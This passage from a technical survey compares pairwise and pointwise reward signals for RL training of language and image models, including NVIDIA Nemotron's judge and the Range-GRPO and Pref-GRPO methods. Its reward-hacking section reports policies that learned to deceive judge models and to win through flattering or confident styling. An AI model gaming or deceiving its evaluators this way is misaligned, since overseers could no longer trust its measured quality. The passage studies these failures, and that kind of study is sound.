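To measure how much comparing answers helps, the developers also built a pointwise version that uses the same principles to score one answer at a time. The table shows each judge's accuracy in percent, with Qwen3-235B as the underlying model.

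| Benchmark | Pointwise version | Pairwise version |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench v2 | 86.1 | 90.7 |
| PPE Preference (Chinese) | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| RM-Bench | 91.1 | 93.0 |
| JudgeBench | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| **Average** | 86.1 | 89.4 |

The gap is largest on PPE Preference, which uses real users' votes, and smallest on JudgeBench, where most questions have a correct answer. This supports using comparisons to reward taste and absolute checks to reward following facts and rules. Besides seeing both answers, the judge benefits from listing their differences before comparing them. Without that step, average accuracy fell to 87.5 percent.

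The developers then trained an in-house policy with 235 billion parameters, changing only the source of the reward.

| Benchmark | Standard reward model | Pointwise version | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
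| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| **Average** | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The full system has the best average, but JudgeMark-v2 accounts for most of the gain over the standard reward model. Without that benchmark, the averages are 74.6, 74.4 and 75.6, a gain of one point. The EQ-Bench score fell by a point, although the system's principles include emotional support. The 4.2-point improvement on IFScale is the most relevant to the combined reward, since the checks measure whether responses follow explicit instructions.

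It is unclear how much of that improvement comes from the checks. The developers don't give the value of $\gamma$ in the main text or the appendix, and they report no experiment that varies it or removes the checks. The results support the whole reward system over a standard reward model, but they provide no evidence on how to weight its two parts.

The balance between the two rewards seems to have changed during training. The judge compares each pair in both orders and calls it a tie if the verdicts conflict. The share of ties rose from about 30 percent at the start to 45 percent by step 70, compared with 6 to 20 percent on the accuracy benchmarks. As ties become more common, the checks account for more of the difference between answers, even if $\gamma$ stays the same.

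### Choosing the weight

Once both signals have the same spread, the best weight depends on how well each tracks true quality and how much their errors overlap. Let $c_p$ and $c_a$ be the correlations of the comparisons and the scores with true quality within a group, and let $\rho$ be their correlation with each other. The mixture $(1-\lambda)\,z^p + \lambda\,z^a$ correlates best with quality when

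$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} = \frac{c_a - \rho\,c_p}{c_p - \rho\,c_a}$$

provided that both the top and the bottom of the right-hand side are positive. Suppose the comparisons have a correlation of 0.8 with quality, the scores have 0.6, and their errors are unrelated, which makes $\rho$ 0.48.

| Weight on the scores, $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the mixture with quality | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

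The best mixture puts about 30 percent of the weight on the scores and is only slightly better than the comparisons alone. The gain disappears if the errors in the two signals are too strongly correlated. If one language model supplies both signals and overrates the same long or confident answers each time, $\rho$ might be 0.75, and the best weight on the scores is then zero. A second signal is likely to add more if it comes from a different source, such as an automatic check.

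No published experiment seems to vary the weight between a pairwise reward and an absolute score while keeping everything else fixed. The closest experiment, in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), adds a diversity reward to a pairwise preference reward when training for role-play. Answers became steadily more varied as the diversity weight increased. At weights above 0.8, the main measure of diversity was more than 30 percent higher than with GRPO, while role-playing quality hardly changed. This shows that a second reward need not damage the first, but diversity is a separate goal, whereas absolute scores and pairwise comparisons usually measure the same one.

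Other experiments vary the weight between two absolute rewards. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a reward for a whole attempt at a household task with a reward for each step. *SCRIBE* (2026) combines a reward for the final outcome with a reward for the process that led to it. The table shows success rates in percent as the weight moves toward the more detailed reward.

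| Weight on the more detailed signal | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Mathematics (MATH500) | Harder mathematics (AIME25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9 | – | – |
| 0.1 | – | 92.1 | 51.7 |
| 0.25 | 91.2 | – | – |
| 0.3 | – | 95.8 | 63.3 |
| 0.5 | 93.1 | 91.0 | 51.7 |
| 0.7 | – | 82.7 | 33.4 |
| 0.75 | 92.4 | – | – |
| 1 | 84.6 | – | – |

Each curve peaks in the middle, as the formula predicts when each signal contains something the other lacks, but the peaks differ in position and sharpness. On household tasks any weight from 0.25 to 0.75 worked well, while on AIME25 moving from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the score by more than 11 points. *GrammarRL* (2026) also found that mixtures of two rewards beat either alone and that the best mixture depended on the task. Wang and colleagues got their best result on chart questions with $\lambda$ at 0.5, and they warn that other tasks and models may need a different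 value.

Changing a weight can also have little effect over part of its range. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correct mathematics answers at 1 and lowered the weight on the length limit. Reducing it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points, with either GRPO or GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

GDPO may be insensitive to the weight partly because it penalises a rare failure heavily. If 15 of 16 answers respect the limit, the remaining one has a standardised length reward of −3.87. A weight of 0.5 makes that a penalty of 1.94, while a correct answer gains only 1 when half the group is correct. The two nearly cancel only when the weight falls to 0.25. GRPO adds the rewards before normalising and was about as insensitive, so this can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues point out that the policy learns to shorten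 its answers much faster than it learns to solve harder problems. Changing the weight had a steadier effect after they gave the length reward only to correct answers.

Any single weight may be unsuitable for a whole training run, because the noise in each signal and how close the answers are both change from group to group. In the household tasks, the best fixed weight gave a success rate of 93.1 percent, and a version that adapted the weight reached 96.9 percent.

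## Tie-breaking, staged and uncertainty-based combinations

A fixed weight mixes scores and comparisons in the same proportion for every pair of answers. Some systems vary the proportion. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use a ranking only when two scores tie. PoLi-RL trains on absolute scores before it adds relative ones. Range-GRPO compares scores in pairs and discounts the pairs whose scores are uncertain.

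### A judge that scores and ranks

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an open language model with 31.6 billion parameters whose training ended with RLHF. The reward came from a generative reward model that NVIDIA built from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. Given a conversation and two candidate answers, the reward model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The ranking scale has no middle value, so it doesn't allow ties.

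NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO on human judgments and some synthetic safety data, showing it each pair in both orders. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the correct scores, $g_r$ for the correct ranking, and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_r$ for the judge's predictions. The judge's reward is

$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |p_1 - g_1| - |p_2 - g_2| - |p_r - g_r|$$

where $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct scores are 4 and 3 with a ranking of 2, and the judge gives 4 and 4 with a ranking of 3. It loses one point for the second score and one for the ranking, so its reward is −2.

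Two features of this formula make ties likely to matter later. First, it uses absolute error, which, unlike squared error, favours predicting the median. If similar answers received scores of 3, 4 and 4, the best prediction is 4 rather than 3.67, so the judge has little reason to use fractions. Second, the formula has no term for agreement between the three numbers, so a judge can give two answers the same score and still rank one far above the other.

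### Sixteen comparisons in a circle

During RLHF, the policy generates 16 answers to each prompt. Judging every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a circle and compares each one only with the next, which takes 16. These comparisons can all run at once because, unlike the rounds of a tournament, none depends on the result of another.

Each answer appears in two comparisons, first in one and second in the other. If the judge adds the same bonus to whichever answer comes first, every answer's average rises equally and GRPO removes the increase. This does not hold when the bonus creates or breaks a tie.

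Ranking answers in a circle by wins alone would work poorly. Each answer could win only zero, one or two comparisons, and in a randomly ordered circle the eighth-best of 16 answers would beat both its neighbours 27 percent of the time. Absolute scores make the scheme workable because an answer that scores 5 can rank above one that scores 3 even if the judge never compares the two. This relies on the judge using the same scale in every comparison, even though it sees each answer next to different neighbours.

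### The tie-breaking rule

If the two scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ differ, NVIDIA ignores the ranking. If they are equal, the ranking $s_r$ changes both:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5)$$

The midpoint of the ranking scale is 3.5. Two answers tied at 4 with a ranking of 2 become 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of 3. If the scores are 4 and 3 with the same ranking, the gap stays at 1.

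| Ranking | Result if both score 4 | Gap | Gap if they score 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first far better) | 6.5 and 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.5 and 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 and 3.5 | 1 | 1 |

The rule can lower an answer's reward when the judge raises its score. Suppose the ranking is 2, the first answer scores 4, and the judge raises the second answer's score from 3 to 4. The scores are now tied, so the rule lowers the second answer's reward from 3 to 2.5 and raises the first's from 4 to 5.5. The rule can also create a larger gap between two answers than the scores alone could. A tie with a ranking of 1 produces a gap of 5, while two scores can differ by at most 4.

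NVIDIA then averages each answer's results from its two comparisons, which halves the jump. Suppose the four answers about the sky are arranged in the circle in the order A, B, C, D, and the judge always scores them 5, 4, 4 and 2, so only B and C tie. The table shows how the ranking of B and C changes the rewards and GRPO's advantages.

| Ranking of B against C | Reward for B | Reward for C | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
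|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 4.00 | 4.00 | +1.15, +0.23, +0.23, −1.61 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 3.75 | +1.13, +0.45, 0.00, −1.59 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 3.25 | +1.03, +0.83, −0.41, −1.44 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 2.75 | +0.89, +1.07, −0.71, −1.25 |

With a ranking of 3, the rule separates B from C and leaves the rest almost unchanged, as a tie-breaker should. A ranking of 1 moves B ahead of A, even though the judge scored A a point higher when comparing them directly.

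Rewards also depend on where answers happen to fall in the circle. If the order were A, B, D, C, then B and C would not be compared and both would keep a reward of 4. In a group of 16, two given answers are neighbours only 13 percent of the time. An answer that happens to sit next to a weaker answer with the same score therefore gains over an equally good answer whose neighbours have different scores.

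Multiplying the correction by 0.1 would avoid the jump, since the gaps would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, always less than one point of score. A group in which every answer scores 4 would still provide a training signal, because GRPO enlarges even tiny differences. In defence of NVIDIA's design, a consistent judge should rarely give two answers equal scores and then an extreme ranking. If nearly all ties come with a ranking of 3 or 4, the two designs would behave much alike, but NVIDIA doesn't report how often each ranking accompanies a tie.

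### Length control and results

NVIDIA adjusts the averaged score for length to get the final reward, because it found that the policy's reasoning grew rapidly during RLHF even though the judge reads only the final answer. One length term gives the shortest reasoning in a group 0.5 points more than the longest, and another does the same for the final answers. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer can each receive another 0.5 points, but only if the answer's averaged score is at or above the 80th percentile of its group.

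The two length terms can outweigh the tie-breaker. A ranking of 3 separates two tied neighbours by half a point after averaging, but the length terms can separate them by a whole point in the other direction. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30 percent during training without a loss of accuracy.

The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test set rose steadily during training. The finished policy scored 67.7 on Arena-Hard v2, compared with 57.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and 48.6 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. But the three models differ at every stage of training, starting with their initial data. NVIDIA reports no run without the tie-breaking rule and none with all 120 comparisons in place of the circle. The recipe can produce a competitive model, but these results don't show whether the rule helped.

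### The recipe in Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra

NVIDIA kept the judge's basic design in its larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026), which covers a 120-billion-parameter model, describes its RLHF as similar to Nano's. The new judge also follows written principles, which let NVIDIA steer the policy on matters such as safety and how the model describes its identity. The judge's model card, *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (NVIDIA, 2026), still lists a helpfulness score for each answer and a ranking of the pair.

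NVIDIA also used the judge in more of Super's training. Nano trained with it only in a separate RLHF stage, while Super trained with it alongside mathematics, programming and other tasks, and then again in a final RLHF stage. The published recipe for that final stage, NVIDIA's *RLHF (Stage 3)*, keeps Nano's 128 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. It adds a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, for moving away from the reference policy. The earlier reinforcement learning stages had no such penalty.

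NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that policies got better at exploiting a weaker reward model as they became more capable, so NVIDIA built the new judge from the 550-billion-parameter Ultra model itself. If a prompt comes with several principles, the judge gives two scores and a ranking for each principle and then makes an overall judgment. Only the overall scores serve as the reward. RLHF now trains a specialist "chat teacher" instead of training the final model directly. The final model learns to imitate the behaviour of this and other teachers, more than ten in total.

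Neither of the later reports restates the tie-breaking formula. The Super report calls its method "similar", which suggests that Super kept the rule. In the Ultra report, "overall scores" could mean the scores before or after the ranking breaks any ties. All three models clearly use a judge that reads two answers together and returns both a preference and absolute scores.

### Absolute scores first, relative scores later

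Staged methods change the mix of reward signals over time. In *PoLi-RL*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to rate how similar two texts are in a given respect. For example, a three-point shot and a free throw are similar as activities but not in the player's distance from the basket. The policy reasons about the texts and rates their similarity from 1 to 5, with a human rating as the correct answer.

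This setup differs greatly from chatbot training because the policy outputs a score, and the comparisons are between its ratings of different inputs rather than between two answers to one prompt. The experiment is still useful because it tests a way of ordering the two kinds of reward.

In the first stage, most of the reward depends on how close the policy's rating $p$ is to the human rating $g$:

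$$R_{\text{point}} = 1 - \frac{|p - g|}{4}$$

The policy also receives a smaller reward for getting the basic verdict right (ratings of 3 or more count as "similar") and another for using the required format.

The second stage keeps $R_{\text{point}}$ and adds two relative rewards. The dataset often contains the same two texts twice, with a different respect in which to compare them. Let $d$ be the difference between the policy's two ratings and $d^{*}$ the difference between the human ones. Then

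$$R_{\text{pair}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{|d|}{4} & \text{if the human ratings tie} \\[2mm] \dfrac12 + \dfrac12\left(1 - \dfrac{|d - d^{*}|}{4}\right) & \text{if the policy has the right order} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The other relative reward uses a list of $N$ inputs. If the policy's rating has rank $k$ in the list and the human rating has rank $k^{*}$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{list}} = 1 - \frac{|k - k^{*}|}{N-1}$$

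The policy generates eight ratings for each of 24 inputs. Song and colleagues put the first rating of every input in one list, the second in another, and so on. Each rating then gets its own reward, whereas a single correlation for the whole batch would give good and bad ratings the same reward.

The relative reward can distinguish errors that receive the same absolute reward. Suppose humans rate two inputs 4 and 2, and the policy rates them 5 and 2 in one list and 3 and 3 in another. Its rating of the first input is one point off in both lists, so $R_{\text{point}}$ is 0.75 both times. But $R_{\text{pair}}$ is 0.875 in the first list, which has the right order, and zero in the second, which has a tie.

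The table shows Spearman's rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, for Qwen3-8B. A policy that put every input in the same order as the human ratings would score 100.

| Training | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None, with examples in the prompt | 37.9 |
| One list-based reward for the whole batch, from the start | 38.2 |
| First stage only | 44.8 |
| First stage only, without the reward for the basic verdict | 44.2 |
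| Both stages | 48.2 |
| Both stages, without $R_{\text{list}}$ | 46.7 |
| Both stages, without $R_{\text{pair}}$ | 47.6 |

Two thirds of the total gain came from the first stage. The list-based reward failed on its own, which could be because the policy needed to train on absolute scores first, or equally because that run gave the whole batch a single reward. No ablation used the combined reward from the start or simply extended the first stage. The ablations therefore show that relative rewards helped a policy that had already learned to rate, but not whether the order of the stages matters.

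Within the second stage, the balance between the rewards mattered little.

| Weight on $R_{\text{point}}$ | Weight on $R_{\text{pair}}$ | Weight on $R_{\text{list}}$ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 47.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 48.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 47.8 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 47.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 47.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 47.4 |

All seven results lie within 0.9 points of each other. Each setting has only one result, so chance could account for much of the variation. Weights also matter less when the signals are correlated, and the three rewards usually agree because a rating closer to the human one tends to improve the order too. List length had a larger effect, with a correlation of 47.2 for 16 inputs, 48.2 for 24 and 46.8 for 48. In the first stage, changing the weight on the basic verdict from 0.1 to 1 moved the result by less than 0.3 points.

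Song and colleagues also tried a simpler version, without $R_{\text{pair}}$, on rating translation quality. The second stage raised the rank correlation from 51.7 to 54.3. The Pearson correlation, which also depends on the sizes of the gaps between ratings, rose only from 50.6 to 51.1. The relative reward mainly improved the order, which is what it measures. Both tasks are unusually favourable to it because success means putting inputs in the right order, and the correct order is known during training.

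The HelpSteer2-Preference reward model lost its rating scale when its training switched to preferences. PoLi-RL guards against this by keeping the absolute reward in the second stage. Without that reward, the policy could rate every input one point too high and $R_{\text{list}}$ would not fall. Song and colleagues halved the absolute reward's weight but did not remove it, so they did not test how much of it the policy needs to keep its rating scale.

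### Turning scores into intervals

*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) makes the weight depend on measured error. The researchers had correct answers for a set of mathematics problems but treated a set of general questions as unlabelled. A language model could judge answers to both, but its scores would sometimes be wrong, so they replaced each score with an interval that should contain the true reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one).

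To build the intervals, a small judge model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, first reads eight answers to a problem together and grades each one 0, 0.5 or 1 on five criteria. Three criteria cover whether the answer holds up when checked, whether it meets the requirements and whether the reasoning supports it. The remaining two measure how far the other seven answers agree with it. A simple model made of decision trees then learns from labelled examples to predict a reward from the five grades.

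The researchers then use conformal calibration, which measures how far the predictions miss on further labelled examples and uses those errors to turn each new prediction into an interval. In the simplest version, if 90 percent of the predictions are within 0.2 of the true reward, a new prediction of 0.7 becomes an interval from 0.5 to 0.9. The full version also lets the width vary with the prediction and, because the policy changes, gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the policy's current answers.

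Let $c_i$ be the midpoint of answer $i$'s interval and $h_i$ half its width. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i} \omega_{ij}\,(c_i - c_j), \qquad \omega_{ij} = \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda}$$

Each answer's advantage is its average reward lead over the other answers, with less weight on a lead when either answer's interval is wide. The constant $\lambda$ controls how much interval width reduces the weight. If every interval shrinks to a single point, all the weights are 1 and the formula becomes Dr. GRPO's advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean.

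An example from the paper, with $\lambda$ at 1, shows how the weights can change the direction of an update.

| Answer | Interval | Midpoint | True reward | Advantage from midpoints | Advantage from Range-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.54 | +0.113 | +0.082 |
| B | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | −0.007 | +0.002 |
| C | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.107 | −0.085 |

B trails A by 0.12, but A's interval is wide, so this comparison has a weight of only 0.72. B leads C by 0.10 with a weight of 0.94. After weighting, the lead slightly outweighs the deficit, so B's advantage changes from negative to positive. An earlier method, UARM, computes each answer's advantage first and then multiplies it by a positive number that depends on the answer's uncertainty. This can shrink B's negative advantage but cannot make it positive.

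The correction is small, though. B is truly the best answer but is still reinforced far less than A. With $\lambda$ at 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, neither half-width can exceed 0.5, so no comparison can lose more than half its weight.

The training logs contain a similar case. Seven of eight answers were correct, and one of the seven had a wider interval and a midpoint just below the group's average. Range-GRPO changed that answer's advantage from negative to positive. This would hardly affect training, because under the formula the advantage rises only from −0.002 to +0.003, while each of the other six correct answers gets +0.09.

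Range-GRPO's weights also discount the difference between two answers when the predictions for those answers are uncertain. The difference can be more certain than the predictions, because an error shared by every answer to a prompt cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A judge that compared the answers directly might detect such a difference with confidence, but Range-GRPO builds all its comparisons from separate predictions.

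### Results for Range-GRPO

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 labelled mathematics problems and 1,024 unlabelled questions from MMLU-Pro. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge. TraPO is an earlier method that selects unlabelled questions on which the policy's progress resembles its progress on labelled ones.

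| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| TraPO | 40.6 | 52.9 |
| UARM | 39.1 | 50.0 |
| Range-GRPO | 42.7 | 56.6 |
| Training with correct answers to all the questions | 41.9 | 57.8 |

Range-GRPO performed nearly as well as training with all the correct answers, and it used 18 percent fewer generated responses than TraPO, including the judge's. But each of the first three results comes from a single run, and UARM differed from Range-GRPO in more than its weighting, with a different reward model and a learning rate one third as large. The experiment also lacks the most informative baseline, Range-GRPO's own scores without the interval weights.

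Lee and colleagues did include that baseline in a smaller test, in which GPT-2 had to pick the right word from ten by a hidden rule. Range-GRPO reached 39.4 percent accuracy, compared with 31.8 percent for Dr. GRPO with the interval midpoints and 20.4 percent for UARM. Over three runs, the standard deviations were 7.7 points for Range-GRPO and 14.1 for the midpoints. The gap between those two could easily be chance, so the weights still have more support from theory than from experiments.

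### Which signal to trust, and when

The three methods can give different results for the same pair. Suppose a judge scores two answers 4 and 3 but ranks the second slightly ahead. NVIDIA's rule puts the first answer ahead because its score is higher. A staged method would use the scores early in training and give weight to the ranking later. Range-GRPO would reduce the first answer's lead if the scores were uncertain, but it could not put the second answer ahead of the first, because it doesn't use a ranking.

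Tie-breaking treats any difference in scores as more trustworthy than the ranking. The ranking's influence therefore depends on how coarse the scores are. If the developer averages several scores per answer, most ties disappear and the ranking rarely affects the reward, even though it is as accurate as before.

Staging assumes that the right balance changes during training, and that it does so at the same time for every prompt. ArenaRL found that scores bunch together as the policy improves, which gives the first assumption some support. The second is harder to defend, because a policy can produce 16 nearly identical answers to an easy prompt and widely varying answers to a hard one in the same batch.

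Intervals adapt to each pair, but they require examples with known rewards and assume that the judge's grades mean the same thing for new answers as for the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues correct for changes in how often each pattern of grades appears, but they cannot correct for a pattern that no longer indicates a right answer. For mathematics, a developer can keep collecting labelled examples cheaply. For essays or advice, the known rewards would have to be human ratings, which are inconsistent.

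Intervals could also improve tie-breaking. A developer could use the ranking whenever two scores' intervals overlap, instead of only when the scores are equal. Scores of 4 and 3, each with a margin of 0.8, would count as a tie, while scores of 5 and 1 with the same margins would not. The ranking could then settle uncertain comparisons however finely the judge grades. Neither NVIDIA nor Lee and colleagues tested this combination.

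## Reward hacking and generalisation

When reward rises during training, the answers may be improving or the policy may be exploiting a weakness in the judge. Researchers use three kinds of test, which differ in how well they distinguish these possibilities.

The easiest test is to measure the reward with the same judge that trained the policy. Choi and colleagues also measured it on prompts held out of training, where their rank-based method again beat GRPO. Held-out prompts help only a little, because they rule out memorised prompts as the cause of the gain, but a judge that overrates long answers will overrate them on new prompts too.

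It is better to grade a policy with a judge that played no part in training it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained policies with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, then graded them with GPT-OSS-120B, which it used only for evaluation. The Qwen runs are probably the cleaner test, since the two GPT-OSS models come from the same developer and may favour similar responses.

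The hardest test of generalisation is performance on tasks unlike those in training, preferably tasks whose results a program can check. Choi and colleagues partly met this standard with IFEval, in which a program checks whether responses follow instructions such as a ban on commas. Only outside judges and unfamiliar tasks provide evidence of generalisation, and outside judges can be fooled too.

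Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B in place of human judgment. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, trained policies with GRPO against those judges, and used GPT-OSS-120B to score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. Policies trained against small judges that gave a score directly showed ordinary reward hacking, with the training reward rising while the GPT-OSS-120B score eventually fell.

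When the small judges reasoned before scoring, both scores rose. But the researchers read the answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive the judges instead of helping the user. The same deception worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard v2, which had no role in training. A policy based on Llama 3.1 8B won about 90 percent of its creative writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above OpenAI's o4-mini. A good result from an outside judge is therefore much more convincing when someone has also read the answers.

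### Pref-GRPO

The most direct case for pairwise rewards as a defence against hacking comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev using GRPO and two reward models that score one image at a time, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and their quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

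Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to *illusory advantage*, in which GRPO enlarges the small gaps between the scores of similar images. HPSv2's scores were more tightly bunched than UnifiedReward's, and the policy trained on them broke down sooner, which fits this explanation. They also blame the objective itself, because maximising a score reinforces any increase, including one that comes from the reward model's mistakes. Clipping the advantages would slow the policy's drift towards those mistakes without changing its direction.

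Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. The policy makes eight images for each prompt, and a model called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair. Computing rewards this way took 7 seconds per training step, up from 3.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 48.2 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 46.8 | 1.34 |
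| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 50.2 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | – | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 51.9 | 1.44 |

The first three columns measure how well images follow their prompts. UnifiedReward is the baseline for the gains reported here. UniGenBench is the team's own benchmark, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each image against specific requirements. ImageReward is a model of image quality that was not used in training. Pref-GRPO did best on all four measures, and its largest gains over UnifiedReward were in writing text inside images (from 34.4 to 47.1) and logical reasoning (from 32.1 to 44.1). Gemini judged each image alone, so a policy that had only learned to win comparisons would have had no advantage.

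The fourth row is a control in which Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary UnifiedReward scores of each pair of images and trained on the resulting win rates. The dark style largely disappeared, so they conclude that the relative objective is the key to stable training. But this change accounted for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that Pref-GRPO gained on UniGenBench, and about a quarter of its gain on GenEval. The rest came from switching to a different judge that sees both images.

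It is also unclear why turning scores into win rates should prevent hacking. Wang and colleagues point to the larger spread of win rates, but GRPO divides by that spread when it computes advantages. If a consistent judge slightly favours dark images, the darkest of eight nearly identical ones wins every comparison and gets the largest advantage. The conversion does limit the size of that advantage, which may be its real benefit. This would fit Fu and colleagues' finding that rescaling raw scores to a fixed range prevented most of the damage from hacking.

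The HPSv2 results show that reward hacking can go undetected even by quality measures not used in training. The policy trained on HPSv2 scored higher than the original model on ImageReward and on two other quality measures that were not used in training. It scored worse only on the benchmarks for following prompts, so a developer who relied on the quality measures would have concluded that training had worked.

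Wang and colleagues tested robustness by randomly reversing 10 percent of the judge's preferences, which lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.5 to 67.9. This suggests that the method tolerates random noise, but it is little evidence about reward hacking, because random errors tend to cancel out, while a policy that hacks the reward exploits consistent errors.

They also combined the pairwise reward with an absolute score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The UniGenBench score rose from 69.5 to 70.0 and the GenEval score from 70.5 to 71.3, but all four measures of image quality fell slightly. The researchers saw no obvious hacking and suggest that the win rate stabilised training. They report only one mixture, so the result doesn't show how much weight the absolute score can safely be given.

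Human evaluation was limited to five annotators, who checked 400 of the requirements that Gemini had judged. Gemini agreed with their majority verdict 83 percent of the time. This supports using Gemini as the benchmark's judge, but it isn't a human comparison of the trained models. All of the evidence also concerns images, where the policies exploited colour and brightness. Language models can exploit other weaknesses, such as a judge's bias towards long, confident or flattering answers.

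### Biases in comparisons of text

Comparing text answers directly can make a judge easier to sway than scoring them separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had four language models each choose between two answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of cases when comparing the answers directly, but in only 9 percent when scoring them separately. The rates were similar for all three styles, and larger judges did no better than smaller ones.

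Coarse scoring could explain part of the difference. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, separate scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases, while direct comparisons tied in only 2 to 7 percent. A judge that rarely gives two answers different scores will rarely change its verdict. But Tripathi and colleagues tested pairs in which one answer broke the formatting instructions. Giving that answer a confident tone sharply lowered the accuracy of direct comparisons, especially when it broke only one or two instructions, but hardly affected the accuracy of separate scores. They recommend absolute scores for tasks such as following instructions.

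Tripathi and colleagues did not train any policies on their judges' verdicts, which the judges gave without reasoning first. Separate scores may offer less protection in training than in this test, because GRPO can turn even a tiny bonus for flattery into a large advantage.

Liu and colleagues trained policies and repeated their experiment with judges that compare two answers. Reasoning judges again had the advantage over judges that answer directly. One of the resulting policies, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, beat several frontier models on both the difficult prompts and the creative writing prompts in Arena-Hard v2. A model that small is very unlikely to have won by giving better answers, so pairwise comparison does not seem to have prevented the deception.

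In a smaller experiment, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with each kind of judge and found a trade-off. The pairwise judge led to better safety results, but the paper prioritised usefulness and so used the pointwise judge for its main results.

None of these experiments measures answer length. Earlier results on length are mixed. Policies trained with the General Preference Model wrote longer answers than those trained with Bradley–Terry rewards, while BRPO's pairwise judge led to shorter ones. A bias towards longer answers therefore seems to depend more on the particular judge than on whether it compares answers.

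### Generative reward models on unfamiliar data

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) measured both generalisation and the effect of length. They trained two types of reward model on the same 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The *discriminative* model is a standard Bradley–Terry model. The *generative* model is a language model that reads two answers and predicts "A" or "B". The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of both models when trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

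| Reward model | New Unified-Feedback pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Discriminative, also trained to generate text | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The plain discriminative model did better than the plain generative model on pairs like those in its training data, but worse on the two unfamiliar tests. The same pattern held with a smaller base model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strong language model easily overfits when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, whereas reading two answers and an instruction together is a harder and more varied task.

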